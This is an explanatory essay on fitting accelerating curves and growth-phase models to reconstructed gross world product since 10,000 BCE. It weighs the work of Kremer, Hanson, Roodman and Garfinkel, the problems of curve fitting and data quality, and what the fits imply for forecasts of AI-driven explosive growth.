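# Curve fitting, projectibility and long-run economic growth as evidence about transformative AI

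## Long-run output series and the problem of choosing a curve

Scholars have roughly estimated how much the world economy produced at dates going back to about 10,000 BCE. The estimates rise very slowly for most of that time and very steeply at the end, and a curve that accelerates without limit passes close to most of them. Some forecasters treat this pattern as evidence that growth may speed up again within this century, probably because of artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the fit supports the forecast depends partly on economic history. It is also an old question in the philosophy of science, where drawing a curve through data is the standard example of reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones.

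### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains that it can be calculated either by adding up the value of all goods and services or by multiplying the number of people by their average income, since money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. For the distant past, the second method is the practical one. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts his series in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on $400 a year each, a figure for bare subsistence that he takes from the economic historian Angus Maddison. That makes GWP $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. By 2019 it had reached about $74 trillion in the same dollars, having doubled between fifteen and sixteen times in twelve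 thousand years, with the last doubling taking nineteen years.

The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long GWP takes to double at that rate. At low rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage. In Roodman's series, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, which correspond to doubling times of roughly 2,300, 230 and 23 years.

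### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In everyday speech "exponential" means little more than fast. In mathematics, exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so that every doubling takes equally long, whether the rate is 30% a year or a thousandth of that. The long record of GWP does not look like this, because its doublings have become shorter. Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with a positive power of size. A single equation covers both cases:

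growth rate = s × y^B

Here the growth rate is s · y^B, where y is the size of the economy, s is a constant, and B is the scale exponent. If B is zero, y^B is always 1, so the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the size of the economy doubles its percentage growth rate. If B is 0.5, doubling the size multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the solution for any B other than zero, with y0 as the starting size and t as the years elapsed:

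y = (y0^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

The expression in the brackets explains the odd behavior of the curve. It equals y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy grows. It starts above zero and falls by the same amount, s × B, every year, so it reaches zero at a definite date, t = y0^(−B) / (s × B), when y becomes infinite. The same result follows from the doublings. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next one takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, and that fraction is less than one for any positive B. Infinitely many such intervals add up to a finite total, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

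Take B = 1, a starting size of 1 and s = 1/1600. The solution becomes y = 1600/(1600 − t), with these values:

| Year | Size | Growth rate per year | Years to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0625% | 800 |
| 800 | 2 | 0.125% | 400 |
| 1200 | 4 | 0.25% | 200 |
| 1400 | 8 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 1500 | 16 | 1% | 50 |

In year 1600 the formula divides by zero, so the curve has no value. An exponential curve with the same starting size and initial growth rate would be at about 2.7 that year.

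Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, defines hyperbolic growth by strict proportion (B = 1). In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objected that the important question is whether B exceeds zero, since a curve with a smaller positive exponent (his own estimate is about 0.55) still reaches infinity in finite time. The wider definition, B > 0, is more useful here. A smaller exponent makes the date later. The time left before infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, so an economy growing at 1% a year has 100 years left if B is 1 and 200 years if B is 0.5. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis of an older GWP series, gives exponents of 0.5 to 0.75 and so puts infinity about 200 years after growth reaches 1%. It also reports that actual growth fell well behind this trend during the twentieth century.

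### Many curves through the same points

Projecting any such curve is difficult, as hiding part of the table above shows. Suppose an observer knows only that the size was 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 800. The hyperbolic curve passes through both points, and so does an exponential curve that doubles every 800 years, so the two observations don't favor either curve. But for year 1200 the hyperbolic curve gives 4 and the exponential curve gives about 2.8.

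More observations do not settle which curve is right. Suppose the observer knows all four sizes up to year 1400 and adds the term c × t × (t − 800) × (t − 1200) × (t − 1400) to the hyperbolic formula. This term is zero in each of the four observed years for any number c, so every choice of c yields a curve that fits the observations exactly. For year 1500, one of these curves gives 16, another 3, and another 3,000. The curve-fitting problem is that infinitely many curves pass through or near any finite set of points, and they give different values for the next one.

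Many of these curves are plainly odd. The one that gives 3 in year 1500 also climbs to about 54 in year 400, between observed sizes of 1 and 2. No working scientist would choose it, but the objection is to its shape, since no observation contradicts it. Other rivals are not odd. One follows the hyperbola until year 1400 and then permanently keeps the growth rate it has reached, 0.5% a year. It has no visible kink, agrees with all four observations, and reaches about 22 in year 1600.

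The real record contains a similar conflict. Davidson (2021) compares two trends in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year for some 150 years, while the growth of GWP has accelerated over 10,000 years. Davidson calls the extension of the steady trend the standard story and the extension of the accelerating trend the explosive growth story. He defines explosive growth as GWP growth above 30% a year, or a doubling every two to three years. He puts more weight on the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and increasing weight on the accelerating trend for longer horizons. On the data alone, he would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it.

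Real observations also contain noise, which includes measurement errors and the effects of accidents such as a plague. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* points out that a curve that runs through every noisy point is most likely false. Fitting noise as if it were part of the underlying pattern is called overfitting. To guard against it, statisticians compare families of curves. A family is all the curves of one mathematical form, such as all straight lines, and its adjustable parameters are the numbers set by the data. The exponential family has two, the starting size and the growth rate. The hyperbolic family adds a third, the exponent B. Since setting B = 0 gives back the exponential curve, adding B can never make the best fit worse, so a closer fit alone counts for little in favor of the hyperbolic family.

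Choosing a curve also requires a standard of fit. In the same comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman noted that writers on long-run growth often propose a curve plus an error term without specifying how the errors should behave. Any curve then fits, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses. If each error is assumed to be independent of the last, for instance, a long run of errors in the same direction suggests that the curve has the wrong form.

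Philosophers traditionally held that data alone cannot determine which form of curve to fit, so the form must be chosen on the basis of simplicity, prior probability or a background theory. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober disputed this in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). They used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to argue that data can support one form over another, because the data can be used to estimate how well each form will predict new data.

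### Descriptive fits and causal forecasts

A descriptive fit summarizes how two quantities varied together in a set of observations. A causal forecast relies on a mechanism, meaning the causes, and the relations between them, that produce a pattern and determine when it would stop. The two methods can give the same numbers for a while but very different reasons to rely on them.

Roodman illustrates the difference with a model of the coronavirus epidemic in the United States from the health research institute IHME. The modelers built a hump-shaped curve from the experience of Wuhan and Italy, fitted its early part to American data and used the rest as a forecast. Critics complained that the model left out how the virus spread from person to person. If Americans behaved differently from Italians, the curve would not account for it.

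Roodman argues that the same complaint does not easily apply to the hyperbolic curve for GWP, because the curve is a special case of standard models of economic growth, in which the economy reinvests part of its output in producing more. This is a fair point about the models, but the curve's close fit to the data does not show that they describe what happened. Davidson notes that most papers on long-run growth instead explain the record by a structural change around the industrial revolution that raised the growth rate once. A one-off change gives much less reason to expect another rise in the growth rate.

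### From the curve to transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. By one of Karnofsky's more concrete tests, AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. It need not resemble a human mind, and it could qualify by excelling in a few important fields. In a later note, Open Philanthropy warned that readers tend to imagine something too small, on the scale of what commentators call a "fourth industrial revolution".

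Such definitions leave room for judgment, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observed of the versions then in use. The researcher Ajeya Cotra made the idea measurable by defining transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year. This range has some historical basis, since growth rose about tenfold between 1400 and the early twentieth century, from 0.3% to 3%, and another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%.

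The inference from the fitted curve to AI has five premises:

1. *World output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years.* The support for this premise depends on how well scholars can reconstruct output for ages in which almost nobody measured it.
2. *One accelerating curve fits the record.* Overfitting bears on this premise, and so does predictive accuracy, which is how well a family's best-fitting curve predicts, on average, new data from the same process. A further threat is regime change, a change in the process that generates a series, as distinct from movement along one unchanged curve. A few separate processes in succession could leave much the same points.
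3. *The curve may be projected beyond the record.* The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which predicates are projectible, that is, which descriptions have past instances that give reason to expect further instances. His question applies to "grows hyperbolically" as much as to any other description. The distance between the data and the forecast matters here as well, and so does any mechanism that would keep the curve going.
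4. *The projection means explosive growth this century.* No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the curve must fail somewhere. On the curve itself, growth reaches 30% a year only about three years before infinity if B is 1, and about six years before if B is 0.55. The premise thus needs the curve to hold almost up to the date at which it cannot hold.
5. *AI is the likeliest cause of that growth.* The equation contains only size, s and B, and has no term for AI. Support for this premise has to come from a mechanism.

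Few writers conclude from the curve alone that transformative AI is likely this century. Roodman argues that if the long pattern continues, another economic explosion will follow, with AI the most plausible channel. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls accelerating growth a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the past. Garfinkel found very little empirical support for a long hyperbolic trend and judged a one-off transition at least as consistent with the evidence. Economists still disagree widely about AI's economic effect. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years with forecasts of world growth above 30% a year.

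Davidson's use of the record is more modest than the five premises require. In his shorter account he gives at least a 10% probability to AI-driven explosive growth this century, and at least 25% to a world economy that by 2100 doubles only every 50 years or so. He uses the history of acceleration mainly to answer people who dismiss explosive growth because growth has lately been steady. For that purpose he needs to show only that the steady curve may be wrong, without establishing that the accelerating one is right.

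## Accelerating curves and growth-phase models fitted to world output

World output may have followed a single accelerating curve, or it may have grown in a few long phases, each at a constant rate far faster than the last. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, fitted an accelerating curve to world population, and Roodman fitted one to gross world product. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted phases. All three used much the same estimates of ancient population, so their results differ mainly because of their equations and their assumptions about error.

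### Kremer's regression on population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot drew a hyperbolic curve through two thousand years of population estimates and projected an infinite population for Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was evidently a joke, but the curve does reach infinity at about that time. They treated population as a function of the date. Kremer related the growth rate of population to its size, and his series reached back a million years. He had no output series of that length, so he usually assumed that income per person stayed at a fixed, near-subsistence level, which lets population stand in for output. His theory, in which more people produce more ideas, predicted that population growth would be proportional to population over most of history. In the notation of hyperbolic growth, his regression is:

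population growth rate = s × P^B + δ + error

P is the population at the start of an interval, δ is a constant rate of growth or decline that does not depend on size, and the error is what the other terms leave unexplained. Kremer estimated s, B and δ by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. According to Roodman, one specification, with data up to 1960, gave a scale exponent of 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, and another gave 1.03. A standard error indicates how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. The higher estimate is about eleven standard errors above 0, the exponential case, and about two above 1, the strict proportion that Kremer's theory predicted.

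The curve fails quickly when projected forward from 1960. World population grew by about 1.9% a year in the 1950s. Starting from that rate, with an exponent of 1.22 and ignoring the constant δ, population would become infinite in about 44 years. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Kremer did not forecast an infinite population. Hanson notes that Kremer and other later writers corrected for the recent slowdown, mostly by letting population approach a limit. Output has slowed less than population, and both Hanson and Roodman regard it as the better measure of what an economy can do.

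### Hanson's growth modes

Historians often divide the past into long eras of hunting, farming and industry, and economists usually describe growth within a single era as exponential. Hanson combined the two habits. He took a world output series by the economic historian Brad De Long, replaced its oldest entries with newer population estimates, and had 54 observations going back to 2 million BCE. He revised his paper several times, and the version of May 2000 sets out two models. The simpler one adds up four exponential terms:

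output = a1 × 2^(t/D1) + a2 × 2^(t/D2) + a3 × 2^(t/D3) + a4 × 2^(t/D4)

Each D is the doubling time of one growth mode, and each a is that mode's size at a reference date, so the model has eight adjustable parameters. Every mode exists from the start. A fast mode begins too small to notice, then overtakes the slower ones and sets the growth rate of the whole economy. Roodman points out that this oddly implies the growth process behind the industrial revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago.

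One of the four modes, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum makes the passage from farming to industry too abrupt. His other model therefore drops it and combines three modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y is the output of the new one, and the power a controls how suddenly the new mode takes over. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A very large a makes the economy switch at once to whichever mode is bigger, and an a close to zero makes the change extremely slow. Three modes have six parameters and the two transitions have one power each, so this model also has eight. Hanson's estimates for both models are as follows, with his counts of doublings converted into multiples:

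| Model | Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed relative to the mode before | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 420-fold |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270 times | 180-fold |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 9-fold |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | 79-fold so far |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 480-fold |
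| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 times | 190-fold |
| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times | 590-fold so far |

To compare growth in the hunting phase with an earlier rate, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. He conceded that growth in brain size is not obviously growth in output.

The transition power was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson interprets the high power as a sign that farming replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labor, and the low power as a sign that industry and the older economy helped each other grow. The low power also explains why the CES model can give industry a doubling time of 6.3 years when the world economy has never doubled that fast. The model's overall growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, and with a power of 0.094, the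 ratio of industry's weight to that of the older economy doubles only about every 67 years. In 1750 industry's weight was about 6%, which gives a doubling time of roughly a century, as Hanson reports for that date. In 2020 the two weights are equal and the doubling time is about 12.5 years. The model therefore implies that growth is still rising toward 11 or 12% a year, even if no further mode appears.

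Measured growth has been slower than that. In Roodman's series, the last doubling took nineteen years. The two series are not quite comparable because De Long, unlike Roodman, added an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. But this adjustment probably accounts for only part of the gap.

Hanson fitted the logarithms of output by least squares. He reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of exponentials, 1.7% for the CES model and 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. This is the best evidence in his paper for phases over a single law, but it is weaker than it looks because each of Hanson's models has five or six more adjustable parameters than a hyperbolic curve, and his comparison does not adjust for the closer fit that extra parameters would produce anyway.

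### How Hanson dates the next mode

Neither fitted model produces another mode. To forecast one, Hanson assumed that the next transition will be a random draw from the same fixed distributions as the past ones. Dividing the industrial mode's doubling time by a past speed-up then gives a doubling time for the next mode. In the CES model, the industrial mode doubles in 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks. If the next speed-up matches one of the three earlier ones (factors of about 150, 250 and 140), the next mode will double in 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. The sum of exponentials has more varied speed-ups and gives doubling times of four years, one year, a tenth of a year and a twentieth of a year.

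To date the next transition, Hanson assumed that industry will multiply output by as much as some earlier mode did before giving way to a new one. In the sum of exponentials, this puts the transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, or in 2162 if industry lasts for as many doublings as animal brains did. In the CES model, the corresponding dates were 1976 and 1996, both already past when he wrote, and 2072 using the comparison with brains. He then counted instead the doublings of each mode's own term while that term was the largest, and got 2067 and 2075, or 2120 using brains. The choice between these two reasonable ways of counting therefore moves the date by about eighty years, and the data do not favor either.

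The speed estimates agree much better, to within a factor of two in the CES model. This agreement rests on three ratios, one of which involves brains, and three numbers can easily agree by chance, though Hanson called the precision remarkable. His own check gives the speeds some support, because refitting the CES model to data up to 1900 gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with all the data. But the date of the industrial transition moved from 2020 to about 2060, and the refitted model predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, when the actual rise was 37-fold. The sum of exponentials, refitted in the same way, predicted a 35-fold rise, but Hanson still preferred the CES model.

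He also worked out how a transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks would unfold. If the transition first became noticeable in 2041, it would raise the growth rate that year by 6% of its previous value, after raising it by less than 0.4% the year before. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BCE to 2040.

Hanson softened his conclusion as he revised. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the version quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, this became "could see". The December 2000 version puts the next doubling time in days, but its abstract says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. Two or three past transitions cannot support a much stronger conclusion.

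### Roodman's random process

Roodman posted his technical paper on arXiv in May 2026, but its text is dated June 2020 and its data end in 2019. Its main innovation is how it treats error.

Kremer's method attaches one error of a fixed typical size to the growth rate over each interval. Roodman objects that this is inconsistent once growth depends on size. Suppose that B is 1, that the economy should grow by 10% every five years, and that good luck in the first five years leaves it 10% larger than expected. It will then grow by 11% over the next five years instead of 10%, because a larger economy grows faster. Because early luck affects later growth in this way, an error model that is right for five-year intervals implies a different and more lopsided error for ten-year intervals, but least squares applies the same kind of error to both. This problem is serious for data whose intervals range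 from a few years to many thousands, and it tends to make extreme outcomes seem less likely than they are.

Roodman therefore lets chance act continuously. His equation gives the change in GWP, written Y, over a vanishingly short time dt:

change in Y = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) × dW

The growth term, s × Y^(1+B), represents reinvestment. Dividing it by Y gives the hyperbolic growth rate, s × Y^B. The depreciation term, δ × Y, is a constant percentage loss (or gain, if δ is positive) from causes outside the model. The noise term contains dW, an increment of a continuous random walk, and σ sets the noise's overall strength. The four adjustable parameters are s, B, δ and σ. Because the shocks accumulate from moment to moment, the same equation gives a consistent probability distribution for GWP after one year or five thousand.

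Actual GWP is one path of this process, and running it again from the same starting point would produce a different history. Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed figures most probable, each given the one before. He gave the oldest figures, which are very uncertain, a third of the weight of the newest.

To compare least squares with maximum likelihood, Roodman simulated histories with a known exponent of 0.552 and estimated it with each method. The least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for maximum likelihood. Roodman acknowledges that theory guaranteed this result, since the simulated histories came from his own equation. The exercise measures how much precision his method gains if the equation is right, but it provides no evidence that the equation is right.

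He fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series. Two begin in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one has annual figures after 1950 and the other has one per decade, plus 2019. The last two columns give p-values for two tests of fit. A p-value is the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the model is correct, so a very small value counts against the model.

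| Start | After 1950 | Observations | B (standard error) | Median explosion year (standard error) | Even spread (p) | Independence (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 100 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 million BCE | By decade | 38 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 0.488 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 97 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10,000 BCE | By decade | 35 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 0.489 | 0.007 |

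The explosion year is the year in which simulated GWP reaches infinity, and half the paths simulated from 2019 reach infinity by the median explosion year. Roodman mildly prefers the last version, which starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one figure per decade. The start date keeps the whole series after the development of language, which he thinks changed how technology spreads. Using one figure per decade reduces the effect of short business cycles, where good years tend to precede worse ones, making growth seem less responsive to the size of the economy.

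Under the preferred estimates, the probability that GWP never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69. This number assumes that the equation is exactly right, so it tells us little about the actual world. The version fitted to all the data since 1 million BCE implies that, at that starting date, the economy had only a 2% chance of ever taking off, though it later did.

The estimates are fairly robust to errors in the old data. Roodman scaled each figure down and then up by a factor that reflects its uncertainty, about 2.7 for the oldest. This moved B between 0.49 and 0.62 and the median explosion year between 2050 and 2043. Ending the series in 2000 instead of 2019 had a larger effect on the median year, moving it 16 years earlier, to 2031.

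### What the tests reject

Roodman tested the hyperbolic form against exponential growth by setting s to zero, which removes the reinvestment term and leaves a constant average growth rate plus noise. He used a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are with and without such a restriction. The test statistic was between 39 and 63 in the four samples, and about 4 would have been enough to reject the exponential model at the usual 5% level. This is decisive evidence against a constant average growth rate, but few people believe growth has followed that pattern. Hanson's phases are equally incompatible with it, and the test does not compare Roodman's curve with those phases.

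The other tests check whether the preferred curve is good enough in its own right. If the model is correct, each new figure should fall at a random point in the distribution predicted from the previous one. Over the whole series, a tenth of the figures should land in the bottom tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on. The position of one figure should also not help predict the position of the next. All four samples fail this test of independence. The two with annual data also fail the test of even spread. The two with one figure per decade pass it, though Roodman suspects this is only because they have too few observations to fail.

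Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicts, and growth since 1960 has not accelerated as the model predicts. In the preferred fit, the output figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall progressively higher in their predicted distributions, and those from 1960 onward fall progressively lower. The pattern is stronger when the model is refitted for each date using only earlier data.

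At the 2019 level of gross world product, the preferred values of s and B imply growth of about 7% a year. Actual growth was 2.9% that year and averaged 3.6% a year over the previous nine years. The projection to 2047 therefore assumes that growth will immediately rise to about twice its recent pace.

The noise term helps explain why such a gap is compatible with the model. Roodman gave the term a form that keeps the equation solvable but also makes the noise larger relative to GWP as GWP grows. Under the preferred estimates, the standard deviation of a year's noise rises from about 0.5% of GWP in 10,000 BCE to about 10% in 2019. In his series, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. With noise as large as the model's, a decade of 3 or 4% growth is a moderately unlucky outcome under the model. Roodman warns that tying the noise to the growth term in this way may misstate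 how random economic history has been.

The model still fits the long-run record well. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history that he has seen, though he jokes that this distinction is worth little. The fit supports the claim that growth has tended to rise with the size of the economy over thousands of years. It gives much less support to the claim that this happens from one decade to the next, which the projected date of 2047 requires.

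### One law or several phases

A series of exponential growth phases can follow the same long-run trend as a single accelerating curve. In Hanson's CES model, output grew about 480-fold during the hunting phase, then grew about 250 times faster during the farming phase. If the growth rate instead rose smoothly in proportion to output raised to the power B, matching this change would require 480^B = 250, or B of about 0.9. The transition from farming to industry also gives about 0.9. On average, Hanson's phases therefore amount to hyperbolic growth with an exponent somewhat above Roodman's. Roodman observes that if new phases kept arriving after the same proportional increase in output, with the same speed-ups, they would come faster and faster and output would reach infinity at a finite date.

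On an accelerating curve, the growth rate rises whenever the economy gets larger, whereas in a pure sequence of phases it stays constant for long periods between jumps. If growth came in phases, a fitted accelerating curve should therefore underestimate growth just after a jump and overestimate it later, once the curve's growth rate has passed the new constant rate. Roodman found this pattern for the years since 1820. It is some evidence against the claim that one unchanging law has operated throughout, but it does not prove that phases are real, because a single large disturbance to an accelerating process could also produce it.

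If a single growth law held throughout history, the fitted curve should reach infinity at roughly the same date whichever part of the record it starts from. AI Impacts compared these dates for its own accelerating curve. When the curve starts between about 0 and 500 CE, it reaches infinity between 1700 and 2000. When it starts between 500 and 1000 CE, the date is around 2100, and when it starts between 1300 and 1950, the date is in the later twentieth century. Dates within four centuries of each other show some regularity over so long a record, but many of them have already passed, and a date that moves by centuries is a poor basis for a forecast about this century.

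The two readings differ sharply for the near future. The straight line that Roodman draws through the logarithms of GWP and of the years remaining before 2047 reaches $500 trillion in 2037. If output instead grew from $74 trillion in 2019 with the 15-year doubling time of Hanson's industrial mode, it would reach about $170 trillion by 2037 and keep doubling every 15 years until something replaced that mode. The fit to past phases cannot show whether anything will, because all 54 of Hanson's observations would look the same if industry were the last phase. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. That would explain why the earlier jumps happened when they did, but it does not show that another will follow.

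Each further decade of growth at about 3% is evidence against Roodman's curve, but a growth-phase model predicts such decades until the next jump. If growth is still 3% in 2065, the 95% range around Roodman's median explosion year (2047 plus or minus 16 years) will have passed, but Hanson's dates of 2067 and 2075 will not.

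## What reconstructed historical figures can show

Nobody recorded world output until recently. The series that Kremer, Hanson and Roodman fitted consist of later scholars' estimates, and the older a figure is, the more it depends on assumptions. A curve may fit such a series closely because the world economy followed that curve, or partly because of how scholars estimated the missing figures.

### Where the population figures come from

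For most of the record, output estimates are population estimates with a small adjustment for income per person. In Roodman's series, population grows 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, while income per person rises by 17%.

The population figures for those ten thousand years come from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer used it for 10,000 BCE to 1900, and Roodman for 10,000 BCE to 1400. Roodman reports that different authors' world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the authors largely copied or adjusted one another's figures.

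Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that McEvedy and Jones's population figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries, and that research relying on their 1978 atlas misses the improved estimates published since. McEvedy and Jones also often inferred a population from their view of the local economy, so it is circular for economists to use that population as evidence of economic growth. Independent errors in the country figures would partly cancel in a world total, but errors that come from one shared view of history may not cancel.

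In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's series takes its seven entries for that period from the same atlas.

The figures for dates before 10,000 BCE are weaker still. Kremer and Roodman took them from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey, which Hanson dismissed as decades-old speculation. Hanson preferred newer numbers, including Kenneth Weiss's estimate of half a million people sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman multiplied the inhabited area in Weiss's paper by the population density given there and got 9.65 million, about twenty times the published total. Roodman wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

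### How the income figures are filled in

Roodman sets income at $400 per person in 10,000 BCE and earlier. His next anchors are Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For the dates in between, he assumes that the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population, with a separate ratio for each period between anchors. Under this assumption, each doubling of population raises income by about 3% before year 1, lowers it by 4 to 5% between 1 and 1000, and raises it by about 56% between 1000 and 1500. Each ratio is calculated from the anchors at either end of its period and isn't supported by any observation of income in between.

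Under the last rule, world income per person in Roodman's series falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell. Roodman acknowledges that this is awkward, since historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land.

De Long filled in the period before 1820 differently. He started from the Malthusian idea that population is limited by what people can produce, so a rise in income should lead to a rise in population. From the early nineteenth century until roughly the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long applied this ratio to Kremer's population growth rates as far back as 1 million BCE. Roodman objects that the ratio comes from an era when societies were escaping the Malthusian limit, so it may not hold for the long era when the limit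 was binding. He also found that some of the modern figures behind the ratio, including those for 1800 and 1850, were themselves filled in by assumption.

The two approaches give different histories of income per person, in 1990 dollars:

| Year | Maddison | De Long's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 467 | 404 |
| 1000 | 453 | 494 |
| 1500 | 566 | 512 |

Maddison's figures show income stagnating for a thousand years and then rising, while De Long's put most of the rise in the first thousand years. This changes the growth of total output even when both are combined with the same populations (168, 265 and 438 million in Roodman's series). With Maddison's incomes, output grows by 0.043% a year before 1000 and 0.145% a year afterward, a 3.4-fold increase in the growth rate. With De Long's, the rate rises from 0.066% to 0.108%, a factor of 1.6. Taken alone, Maddison's two rates would imply a scale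 exponent B of nearly 3, and De Long's about 0.75. Two intervals are too few to estimate B, but the example shows how much the apparent acceleration over these fifteen centuries depends on the income figures. Growth accelerates slightly more in Roodman's own series than in Maddison's, because he adopts later revisions for Western Europe that raise income in 1500 to $625.

Hanson and AI Impacts both used De Long's output series, so their results do not independently confirm each other. AI Impacts describes its early income figures as "crude estimates" and says it did not analyze them in depth.

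### Fewer observations than entries

Roodman's preferred series has 36 entries, which give the 35 steps he fits. Twenty-one of the entries are for dates before 1500. Of the income figures for those 21, two come from Maddison's estimates, one is an assumed subsistence level, and 18 are interpolated.

An interpolated value adds no independent evidence for a curve, because it follows entirely from figures already in the series and the rule that connects them. Suppose someone knows output at two dates and inserts nine values between them, assuming constant growth. The series now has ten identical growth rates instead of one. Averaging ten independent measurements would reduce the standard error to about a third of a single measurement's, but these ten rates contain no more information than the original two figures.

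Roodman's method partly protects against this, because in a model with continuous noise, dividing an interval more finely does not by itself give it more weight. But the method estimates the size of the noise from how irregularly the series moves, and interpolated values move smoothly. It can therefore underestimate the noise and overstate the precision of its estimate of B.

Roodman declined to use the population figures in HYDE, a database built for climate modeling, because its authors had interpolated between figures from the same older sources. He warned that such values add "spurious information content" when the model is meant to explain them. His own income figures are open to the same objection. The objection matters little before year 1, when income hardly changes, but more between 1000 and 1500, when rising income accounts for about two-fifths of the growth in output.

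The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the actual ones. In the simplest case, n observations are used to estimate an average, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 36 observations and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 2. The formula does not apply directly to a growth curve, because an error that multiplied every figure by the same factor would cancel out of the growth rates. But it shows how much correlation between observations can reduce the information they provide. The premodern part of Roodman's series combines two estimates of income with populations from one atlas, and his fitted errors also fail the test of independence. The effective size of his series is unknown but probably well below 35, which is a problem for any method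 that needs a large sample, including Akaike's.

### Garfinkel's case against a long hyperbolic trend

Garfinkel compared two explanations of modern growth. In one, the growth rate had been rising with the size of the economy since farming began. In the other, something changed around the industrial revolution and raised the growth rate once. Both explanations fit the rise since 1700, so only older data can tell them apart.

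Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to the atlas's populations from 10,000 BCE onward, adding one entry at a time. With data ending before about 1750, the estimate of B was significantly below 1 but not significantly above zero. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly positive for most of the period, but this depended mainly on one data point, for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without it, B was again not clearly positive until roughly the industrial revolution.

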